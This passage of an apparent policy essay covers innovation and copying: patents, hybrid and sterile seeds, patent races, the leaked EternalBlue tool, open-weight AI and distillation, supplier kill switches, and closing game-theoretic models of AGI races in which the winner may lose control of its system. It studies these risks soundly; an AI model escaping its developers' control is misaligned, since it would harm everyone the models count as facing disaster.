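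These are managers' opinions, and the percentages count every innovation equally. If patents protect a tenth of a firm's innovations, that tenth could still account for most of its profits. But the surveys agree well enough to show that most manufacturers have some protection even where patents are weak. Cohen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Edwin Mansfield, which found that most firms outside the drug industry would have innovated about as much without patents.

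### Seeds that farmers have to buy again

Seeds are a good test of Arrow's argument, because some crops are hard to copy even without legal protection. To produce hybrid maize, breeders inbreed several lines for generations and then cross them. The offspring are much more vigorous than their parents, but a farmer who replants the grain gets a weaker and less uniform crop. According to a rule of the geneticist Sewall Wright, a hybrid with two inbred parents loses about half of its advantage over them in the next generation. If the parents yield 4 tonnes a hectare and the hybrid 10, replanted seed yields about 7. Most commercial farmers would rather buy new seed than lose 3 tonnes a hectare.

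The breeder can also keep the parent lines secret, and a competitor can't easily reconstruct them from a bag of hybrid seed. Wheat, by contrast, mostly fertilises itself, so saved seed grows into nearly the same plant. A farmer can buy a new variety once, replant its seed for years and give some to neighbours.

Private plant breeding concentrated on maize, whose seed farmers had to buy again, more than on wheat. Kenneth Frey, a plant breeder at Iowa State University, counted the scientists working on plant breeding in the United States in 1994. Private companies employed the equivalent of about 510 full-time scientists on maize and about 54 on wheat. The American maize harvest was worth roughly three times as much as the wheat harvest, so companies employed about three times as many scientists per dollar of maize as per dollar of wheat. Universities and government laboratories employed more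 scientists on wheat, nearly 80 compared with about 35 on maize. This is what Arrow would have expected, but maize and wheat also differ in other ways, and some of the gap may exist because breeders found maize easier to improve.

Laws and contracts can partly replace biological barriers to copying. Soybeans breed true, so farmers can replant the seed they save. When Monsanto began selling soybeans that tolerated its weedkiller in 1996, it patented the trait and required farmers to agree not to save seed. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, tried to avoid this restriction by planting cheap soybeans from a grain elevator. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. But Monsanto had to detect and sue such farmers, which sellers of hybrid maize don't need to do.

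In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to give any crop a stronger version of the protection that maize has. The company would insert genes that made a plant's seeds produce a poison late in their development, and a stretch of DNA that blocked the poison. Treating the seed with a chemical before sale would start a process that removed the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop would grow normally, but the seeds it produced wouldn't germinate.

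Campaigners named the method "Terminator". They argued that it would harm poor farmers who depended on saved seed, and that pollen from the altered plants might make some of the seed on neighbouring farms sterile. Supporters replied that companies would fund little research on crops such as wheat and rice while farmers could copy the results, and that sterile seeds would stop altered genes from spreading. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to sell sterile seeds. In 2000 the members of the UN biodiversity convention recommended that governments not approve field trials for the time being. No company has sold the seeds commercially.

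Part of the objection to sterile seed was that sterility by itself gives the farmer nothing in return. Hybrid maize is hard to copy for the same reason that it yields well, so a farmer who dislikes buying it every year at least gets a bigger harvest. Sterile seed might eventually have led companies to breed better wheat, but that benefit was uncertain, and farmers would have been unable to replant their grain from the first harvest.

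### When the prize is too well protected

Control over copying can encourage research, but a firm that can keep the whole prize also has a reason to take it from other firms that were about to win it. Levin and colleagues warn that a larger prize may simply encourage private firms to duplicate one another's efforts.

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models innovation as a race for a patent. Each firm spends money at the start, and spending more makes an early discovery more likely. The first to succeed gets the whole reward. Loury found that firms spend more than is best for society, because each considers its own chance of winning and ignores how its spending lowers the other firms' chances.

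A simplified version shows how large the waste can be. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to both society and the winner on the day someone makes it, and about 10% less for each year people have to wait. A laboratory costs 10 to set up and has about a 10% chance of success each year. With n laboratories, the invention has an expected value today of 100 × n/(n + 1), and each laboratory expects an equal share of that.

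| Laboratories | Value of the invention today | Total cost | Gain to society | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 50 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Society does best with two laboratories. A third would bring the invention forward, adding 8.3 to its value, but would cost 10. A firm opens it anyway because it can expect 25 in prize money, 16.7 of which would otherwise have gone to the other two. Firms keep joining until there are nine laboratories, whose total cost equals the whole benefit of the invention.

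If copying leaves the winner only 30% of the value, two laboratories open, which is the best result for society, and the second just breaks even. If copying leaves the winner 15%, a single laboratory would expect to earn 7.5 from research that costs 10, so nobody does the research. The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the example shows that some copying can prevent a wasteful race, while too much prevents the research altogether.

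Protection also affects how rivals respond to a leader. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) models contests in which extra spending by the firm that is ahead changes how effective the other firm's research is. Under strong protection, the follower's research becomes less effective because the leader closes off the best line of research, while under weak protection it becomes more effective because the follower can use discoveries that leak out. In the model, two evenly matched firms spend most when protection favours the leader only moderately. The model has no sequence of moves, so it can't show how a firm behaves after falling behind. The level of protection that produces the most spending also need not be the best one.

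Some evidence suggests that firms race wastefully for patents themselves. Cohen and colleagues found that electronics firms often patent inventions to bargain with rivals or defend against lawsuits. They suspect that these firms are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. Each firm needs more patents because the others are collecting them. But to get a patent, firms must also publish details they might otherwise have kept secret, and the survey couldn't show whether the waste outweighs this benefit.

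### What governments pay for

As the railway example showed, a government may have reason to pay for a technology that a company would not fund. Arrow's argument alone implies that it should pay for any research whose benefits spread widely. Ding and Dafoe add that a government competing with other states should also ask where the benefits go. They treat how *strategic* a technology is, meaning how much attention it needs from the highest levels of the state, as the product of three things: its importance, the size of the benefits or risks that firms and individual military services ignore, and how far those effects stay within one country.

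The formula multiplies the three factors, so a very low score on any one of them makes the product low. With invented scores, a medical research programme might get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 out of 1, the last because its benefits spread abroad, for a product of 0.07. A new jet engine might score 0.7 on all three, for a product of 0.34. Ding and Dafoe don't suggest that officials should calculate scores this precisely. They also note that the medical research may still deserve public money because it does people good.

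A state may have to pay for a technology because copying is too easy for an inventor to profit, or too hard for a private follower to catch up. Firms underinvest in railways, for example, because much of the benefit goes to others. Aircraft engines are so hard to copy that a newcomer faces decades of expensive learning before it can sell a competitive one, and few firms would start without help. China's engine makers still lag behind the leading producers despite government support.

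### A weapon that leaked

A technology usually works as well after a rival copies it as it did before. But copying can make a cyber weapon much less useful if it exploits a flaw in other people's software, because once the flaw is known, the software's maker can repair it.

The US National Security Agency built a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years and collected a great deal of valuable intelligence. When the agency learned that the tool had probably been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Anyone could then use it, but only against computers without the patch.

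Many computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue. On 12 May a malicious program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine through EternalBlue and other methods, and destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, put the damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, but it also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

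The NSA lost most of the use of its tool, and other states got a weapon whose development America had paid for. A state that expects this has less to gain from building such a tool. Suppose a tool is worth 10 a year to its owner until someone discovers or leaks it. If the chance of that is 20% a year, the owner can expect about 50 in total. If the chance is 50%, the total falls to about 20. Arrow's remark that using information reveals it applies here, since every operation gives the victim a chance to find the tool. The owner can make the tool last longer by using it rarely, but then gains less each year and may still lose it before gaining much.

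The leak doesn't seem to have deterred governments from developing such tools. One likely reason is that most of the damage fell on others. NotPetya hurt American companies, but it also hurt firms and hospitals in many other countries, and the NSA had little reason to count their losses when it decided to keep the flaw secret. The United States may also have reasoned that its rivals were looking for similar flaws anyway, in which case Meselson's advice not to pioneer a weapon for other people would carry less weight.

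### AI models

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone who has it can copy like any other file. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, producing what people in the field call open-weight models. (Theft of secret weights is a matter for a later section.)

Open-weight models have closely followed the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that they lagged by about three months on average. In September 2026, a sizeable gap remained on an index of general ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other leading open models. The difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months, and a model may do better on standard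 tests than in practical work.

A follower can also learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another to reproduce its abilities. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but most leading developers forbid competitors to distill their models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

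These accusations come from competitors who would benefit from restrictions on Chinese companies, and outsiders can't easily check them. The numbers also don't measure how much the accused companies gained. Distillation doesn't replace computing power or skilled engineers, and the Chinese companies have published original research. Still, the episode fits Arrow's account of information well, because a developer can't sell access to a closed model without letting customers see its answers, and it can't always tell which customers are competitors.

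Other developers give their weights away, even though they can't recall copies that people have downloaded and users can train away many of the safeguards. Teece's complementary assets explain much of this choice. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's open-weight Llama models by pointing out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't depend on selling access to AI. It earned its money from advertising on its services, and would benefit if outside developers improved the models and built tools around them. A chip maker or a cloud company can gain in a similar way, because free models give customers something to run on its hardware.

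Developers who are behind also lose less by publishing their model's weights. A company with the fifth-best model would struggle to charge much for access, but by publishing the weights it can gain users and reputation, and make it harder for the leaders to keep their prices high. Some customers also prefer a model they can run on their own computers, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. These reasons to publish weaken as a developer's model gets better or costs more to build. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, its main new model of April 2026, though in August it published those of another model, Muse Glimmer.

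If copying takes only a few months, Arrow's argument suggests that companies should hesitate to pay for the next model. Suppose a model costs 2 billion dollars and earns an extra 300 million a month until others catch up. The developer recovers 0.9 billion with a three-month lead and 3.6 billion with a twelve-month lead, and needs almost seven months to break even. Investors seemed to have a similar concern on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value, partly because of the success of a cheap open-weight model from DeepSeek.

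Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta nevertheless plan to raise their combined capital spending by 77%, from 410 billion dollars in 2025 to about 725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. If copying has discouraged investment in AI, other motives have far outweighed that effect.

But most of this money goes into data centres and the chips inside them, which a rival can't download. A cloud company can rent them to users of both open and closed models, so copying may even increase demand for them. The figures therefore reflect investment in complementary assets more than research into new models. We also can't tell from them how much the companies would have spent if their models had been harder to copy. Some of the spending may be a race of the kind Loury described, in which case a little more copying would do no harm.

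Copying has probably had a clearer effect on what the leading companies publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google and Anthropic also keep such details of their leading models largely to themselves. The surveys of manufacturers would lead one to expect this secrecy. As Arrow foresaw, it means that researchers elsewhere have to rediscover what the companies already know.

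## Suppliers who can switch a technology off

An AI company that keeps its model's weights secret can stop serving any customer. Makers of satellites, aircraft and chips sometimes have a similar power over products they have already delivered. A government that relies on such a supplier can keep doing so or pay for a substitute.

Building a substitute is worthwhile when

p·D > C

Here p is the chance in any one year that the supplier cuts the customer off, D is the customer's loss if that happens, and C is the extra yearly cost of the customer's own system. Suppose that for some country D is $30 billion and C is $400 million. If p is 2%, the expected loss is $600 million a year and the country should build its own system. If p is 1%, the expected loss is $300 million and it should stay with its supplier. The two options break even when p is about 1.3%, and few governments could say with any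 confidence whether their own risk is higher or lower than that.

The substitute may also work badly. If it prevented only 60% of the loss, the country facing a 2% chance would save $360 million a year, less than it would spend.

A supplier that wants to keep its customers can promise never to use its switch, but it makes that promise in quiet times, and customers worry mostly about a crisis. Suppose the supplier would lose 5 in sales and reputation by cutting a customer off. In an ordinary year it would gain only 1 by doing so, so it has no reason to break its promise. In a war it might gain 50. Even if the supplier is sincere, twenty peaceful years of good behaviour are weak evidence of what it would do in a war, when the customer would lose the most.

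Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how some states came to control so many switches. Networks that carry money, data and goods tend to form around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"), if it has the laws and agencies to give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange transfers. With the internet, the United States could gather information but had no domestic institution that could order companies to cut another country off. This suggests that buyers can more easily trust a supplier that is unable to use a switch than one that promises not to use it.

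A supplier can also exploit a customer's dependence without cutting off access. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a dominant supplier's power as the gap between what a customer has if it accepts the supplier's demands and what it has if it refuses and loses access. If access is worth 100 to the customer and its best alternative is worth 20, the supplier can demand concessions worth up to 80. If the alternative were worth 60, the limit would fall to 40. A substitute can therefore be worth its cost even if the customer keeps using the supplier's system, so p·D understates the case for building one.

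### The American signal and its rivals

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast timing signals, and a receiver can calculate its position from the signals of at least four satellites. The United States has long offered the civilian signal free, but until 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate so that enemies would gain less from it. Civilian readings in the 1990s could be wrong by up to 100 metres, according to *GPS Modernization*, an American government page. American military receivers could remove the error.

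Civilians found a way to correct much of the error deliberately added to GPS signals. A ground station at a known position can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting errors that another part of the US government had introduced. Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May, and civilian receivers became about ten times more accurate.

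China had already started on its own system, BeiDou. According to Wilson's *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (2017), a staff report for a US congressional commission, China wanted to end its armed forces' reliance on GPS, build a navigation industry and gain prestige. The State Council Information Office's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* (2016), a government white paper, gives national security and economic and social development as reasons.

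Another explanation for China's satellite navigation system goes back to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports the account of an unnamed retired senior Chinese officer. He said the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the second and third, and he blamed the United States for denying China the GPS signal. He called it an unforgettable humiliation that made the army decide to build its own system whatever the cost.

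There is little evidence for this story. Wilson repeats a retired general's account of what his army had concluded, and a later article in the South China Morning Post mentions only "suggestions" that the Americans had disrupted GPS. The deliberate degradation can't have been the cause, because it affected the whole world at once, and *Selective Availability*, the US government's page on the subject, states that it could not be applied to one region. American forces might have jammed the signal locally, or the missiles might have had some other fault.

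The programme began before the crisis. Beijing Review's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* (2016), which reprints the white paper, dates the first BeiDou project to 1994. Wilson writes that the Chinese armed forces had seen dependence on foreign navigation as a weakness since at least the mid-1980s. But the first system served only China and had just two satellites when it started in 2000. Work on a regional system began in 2004 and on a global one in 2009. The events of 1996 may well have strengthened the case for these larger projects.

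China reportedly spent $2.57 billion on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion by 2020, when it completed the global system. That is about $330 million to $390 million a year. If China put the chance of losing GPS at 1% a year, BeiDou was worth its cost as long as losing GPS would do more than roughly $33 billion to $39 billion of damage. A country planning for a possible war with the United States over Taiwan could easily expect that much damage.

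India's system, NavIC, has a similar origin story. The United States is said to have refused India's request for GPS data in 1999, when India was fighting Pakistan in the mountains around Kargil. Lele, answering the question for an Indian defence institute in *Is it true that the United States had denied GPS to India*, found only media references to this and no official information in open sources. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a 2014 *Times of India* article, published fifteen years after the war.

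Some Indian newspapers nevertheless treat the refusal as fact. An article in ThePrint says India was denied GPS access that would have revealed where Pakistani soldiers were. GPS gives users their own position, not the enemy's, so India may have wanted satellite photographs or the more accurate military signal, or the story may have changed in the retelling. India's space agency started developing the system only around 2010, according to Lele. When the last of the original satellites was launched in 2016, Prime Minister Modi explained the system's purpose without needing to cite Kargil. He said that India had depended on other countries' systems and "now we are self-reliant".

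That was premature. ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India's answer to GPS* puts the system's cost at $525 million and reports that only four of its 11 satellites work. Four is the minimum a receiver needs. Several of the satellites' atomic clocks have failed, most recently in 2026, and The Space Review's *NavIC* describes compounding technical setbacks. India still relies heavily on the systems NavIC was meant to replace.

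The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States, which controlled GPS, was an ally. EU officials argued that Europe shouldn't depend on a signal controlled by a foreign military for essential services, and they promised that civilians would run Galileo. They also wanted a share of the market for navigation equipment. In 2001 President Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europeans would become vassals of the United States. By the usual estimate, the system had cost about 10 billion euros by 2020.

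### Why the rivals carried on after 2000

President Clinton's announcement removed the most visible complaint about GPS, but other countries still had reason to worry that the United States could cut them off. In the same statement he said that the United States had demonstrated that it could deny GPS signals region by region when its security was at risk. Foreign militaries could conclude that the United States had given up a crude control that annoyed all users because it now had a more precise one.

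The satellites in orbit also kept the ability to degrade the signal. The government said it had no intention of ever using this ability again, but it went on ordering satellites that had it until 2007. That September the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that the next generation, GPS III, would lack the feature. This was a stronger commitment, because a later president could not reverse it simply by giving an order. But it came three years after China had started its regional system, and the United States could still deny the signal in particular regions.

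Better civilian accuracy even gave China a new reason to build. Wilson dates the country's big effort to create a commercial navigation industry to the years after 2000, when the improved signal had shown how large the market could be. In Europe, by contrast, the private companies that were supposed to pay for much of Galileo saw little profit in competing with a free American signal, and their partnership with the EU collapsed in 2007. Governments then paid for the whole system. As with the railway in the earlier example, the public had reasons to build something that a company would decline, in this case including independence.

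The American decision did keep users on GPS. According to a 2015 European market report cited by Wilson, almost 60% of available receivers could use at least two systems, and all of those could use GPS. Ordinary users trusted the United States enough to keep using its signal, but governments, according to NDU Press (2022), were unwilling to rely on one another for something they now considered indispensable to sovereignty.

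### Starlink in Ukraine

The American company SpaceX sells internet access through Starlink, a network of several thousand satellites. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, can turn coverage on and off. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* treats this ability as a preview of what AI suppliers could do.

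The evidence about Starlink in Ukraine is uneven. Musk has confirmed that in September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched coverage off during the attack, but later corrected this because coverage there had never been on. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian advance near Kherson in September 2022, and that soldiers lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

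The clearest case of SpaceX cutting off service helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company worked with the Ukrainian government to block Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, and Ukraine registered its own terminals so that they would keep working. Nobody disputes that SpaceX can cut off particular terminals in a war zone, but it remains unproven that the company has deliberately cut off Ukrainian units during an operation.

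The EU plans its own network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites and service from around 2030. The contract, signed in December 2024, is worth 10.6 billion euros over 12 years. The European Commission proposed the network on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion of Ukraine and months before the dispute with Musk over Crimea. As with BeiDou in 1996, a frightening episode made an existing plan more urgent.

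### The F-35 and the missing kill switch

In March 2025 President Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine and temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with it. European politicians began to ask whether the United States could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. The American office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, as did several customers, including Switzerland and Belgium, and no public evidence contradicts them.

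The United States has little need for a kill switch in the F-35s it supplies, because they depend on American software updates, files of data about enemy radars, and spare parts from a pool that the programme controls. If the United States withheld these, the aircraft would still fly, but in smaller numbers each month and at growing risk in combat.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had ordered. Turkey has since continued developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. But the Kaan's early models use American engines, and in 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that the US Congress was holding up the engines' export.

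### Chips that report where they are

China's internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain whether its H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. The regulator has published no evidence of either.

Its suspicion had some basis in what American politicians wanted. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location so that the government could detect smuggling. One method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method can't disable a chip, but a customer might still reasonably fear that a government which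 can require location checks will later require a way to switch chips off. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025. In December of that year, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software which customers could choose to install.

The Chinese government also had commercial reasons to complain, since it wants its companies to buy from domestic chip makers such as Huawei. And it had seen an actual cut-off in 2018, when the United States barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and much of ZTE's business stopped within weeks. Farrell and Newman think this led Beijing to reconsider its whole reliance on foreign chips. Ordinary export controls have probably done more to create Chinese competitors than any suspected switch, though a switch would add to the worry because it could disable chips that China already owns.

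### AI models for selected users

The customer never controls a closed AI model, because it runs on computers the supplier chooses. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it more widely to paying users. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking and cyber defence abilities. Google also restricted early access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

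OpenAI limited access for safety reasons, and a model that can break into computers is a poor candidate for general release. But the same model can find weaknesses in a country's own hospitals and banks before an attacker does, so a government outside the chosen group has to defend itself with weaker tools. Britain had partial access, as its AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off and published warnings about what it found. A testing agreement doesn't entitle Britain to use the model, but it means the government doesn't have to rely on the company's word.

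Most other governments' efforts address dependence on foreign AI in general. Just Security lists the French defence ministry's contract with Mistral, a French developer, to keep military intelligence on servers in France, and South Korea's HyperCLOVA X, a model trained on Korean language and culture. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own computing infrastructure, though American cloud companies operate key parts of it. According to the commentary, most countries are doing much less. Several of these projects predate the restricted releases of 2026, so they are weak evidence that governments are reacting to those releases.

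In *The Great AI Game*, a policy paper that an Austrian institute produced with the country's defence ministry, Späth (2026) advises smaller states not to try to build the best models. They can fall back on open-weight models, which no developer can turn off. This fallback lowers D, because losing access to a closed model would set a country back by months rather than leave it with nothing. The advice depends on open models staying close behind closed ones. Späth expects the leading companies to protect their models more tightly, and a few months' delay matters more in cyber defence than in translating documents.

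### Customers who accept dependence

For most countries C is very large. Späth argues that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure every layer of the technology that AI needs, from chips to data centres to models, however much it spent. Other countries can choose their suppliers and bargain over terms, which Späth calls "managed dependency".

The Gulf states have done this on a large scale. In late 2025 the American government approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. G42 had earlier given up Chinese technology under American pressure. These are significant concessions, but the Gulf states have cheap energy and capital that American companies want, so cutting them off would hurt the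 United States more than if they had neither. They could also still turn to Chinese suppliers if the terms became too harsh.

Other customers depend on the supplier for much more than the product. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October 2025, although President Trump had spent much of the year demanding that it hand over Greenland. If Denmark doubted that the United States would help it in a war with Russia, that would be a more serious problem than its fighters' software, and buying a different aircraft would do little to solve it. A different aircraft would also have required Denmark to run two fleets, with separate training and spares.

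A customer can also prepare for a cut-off without replacing the supplier. After the 1973 oil crisis, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together if supplies failed. Just Security proposes similar agreements for AI. The comparison is limited because a government can store oil and chips but not access to a model on someone else's computers.

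Customers sometimes want to leave a supplier but can't. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and threatened foreign firms that traded there, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel, Instex, to get round the sanctions. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020 and closed in 2023. European companies cared far more about the American market than the Iranian one, so almost none used it.

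### How much substitute a customer needs

Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant supplier's power falls quickly when it loses even a little of its market. Their measure of power depends on the supplier's market share and how easily buyers can replace its product. If buyers can substitute moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 3), the standard formula implies that losing a supplier with share s multiplies the cost of what it supplied by 1/√(1 − s).

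| Supplier's share | Cost after losing the supplier, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 85% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 |

The first ten percentage points of market share that a rival gains weaken the supplier about three times as much as the next ten. A customer can therefore become much more secure by keeping a modest alternative in working order, without copying the whole system. Clayton and colleagues worry that governments will go too far. In their simplest model, every country cuts itself off completely from the dominant supplier because each ignores the benefit its participation brings to others, and all end up poorer.

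The supplier can head this off by limiting its own power to coerce. It then demands less from each customer but has more customers to demand it from. The removal of the degradation feature from GPS III is close to what the model recommends, and it shows the difficulty. A limit of this kind reassures ordinary users and friendly governments, whose fear is that the supplier will be careless or greedy. It does little for a country that expects to fight the supplier, since the supplier will always keep some means of denying its technology to an enemy in wartime, as the United States did with regional jamming. (The same reasoning applies to chip-making machines in Taiwan, whose makers can reportedly disable them after an invasion.)

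A supplier's ability to switch a technology off tends to restrain customers that are small, friendly or far behind, but it tends to push customers that are large, hostile and able to afford an alternative into building one. China met all three of the latter conditions with GPS. Between these extremes, the effect depends largely on how often the supplier uses its power, and on whom. Farrell and Newman thought that the greatest danger to American control would come from allies, because they have the money and the positions in the network to build alternatives that others would join.

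A competing supplier may also gain the power to switch its technology off. The Belfer Center's *China's BeiDou* warns that countries that come to rely on the Chinese system may become more vulnerable to Beijing, and China Aerospace Studies Institute's *To Be More Precise* describes a Chinese effort to build BeiDou into infrastructure around the world. Ordinary phone owners have fared better, because most new phones use American, Russian, European and Chinese satellites together, and no single government can cut off all four systems.

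## Models of a race whose winner may lose control

The suppliers in the previous section could control the technology they sold, and their customers worried about how they would use that control. The developer of a very capable AI system might not be able to control it at all, in which case winning the race could bring disaster. No such race has finished yet, so most of the research uses mathematical models of two competing states. The numbers in these models are invented or rough guesses, so the models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead states to race and which lead them to hold back.

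### Two dilemmas

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents one of the simplest models. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a cautious pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. One country is certain to succeed first and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If either has hurried, c is subtracted from both payoffs to account for dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a cautious country facing a hurrying one wins with a lower probability, x.

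Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.2 and c is 10. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| Hurry | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

A country gains by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 78 instead of 70 if the rival is cautious, and 60 instead of 42 if the rival hurries. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both hurry and get 60, although each would have got 70 if both had been cautious.

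If the shared cost rises to 30, the payoffs change:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 70, 70 | 22, 58 |
| Hurry | 58, 22 | 40, 40 |

A country that trusts its rival to be cautious now prefers to be cautious too, because it gets 70 instead of the 58 it would get by hurrying. But if it expects the rival to hurry, it will also hurry, because it gets 40 instead of 22. This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma.

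The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by hurrying alone, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. In this example, the threshold is 0.3 × 60 = 18.

A treaty needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking its promise. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to, so reliable inspections may be enough. With c at 30, a country does best to be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be cautious too.

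### How much safety a racer gives up

Real developers can take more or fewer precautions instead of choosing between two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, allowed for this and became the starting point for much of the later work. In its model, each competitor has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The best performer wins, and the chance that its system works safely equals its safety level.

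A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between the competitors. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a competitor as a disaster.

If the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the leader's safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two equal rivals give up all their safety. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If it is ahead by only 0.2, the chance of disaster is 75%, and halving the enmity to 0.4 would cut that to 50%.

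Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each competitor's capability could be anywhere from 0 to 4, with enmity again at 0.8. By the same formulas, the average chance of disaster is about 19% if both capabilities are public, about 7% if each competitor knows only its own, and zero if neither knows its own or its rival's. Competitors that learn they are far apart are reassured, but those that learn they are close take very large risks. The result depends on how much capability varies. If it ranged only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster would be slightly lower with public capabilities, at 59%, than if each competitor knew only its own, at 63%.

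In that model the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. The more luck matters, the less a competitor gains by cutting safety, and the safer the race usually becomes. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when performance largely decides the winner. In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous if the loser tests its technology too, because the winner's precautions then protect against only part of the risk.

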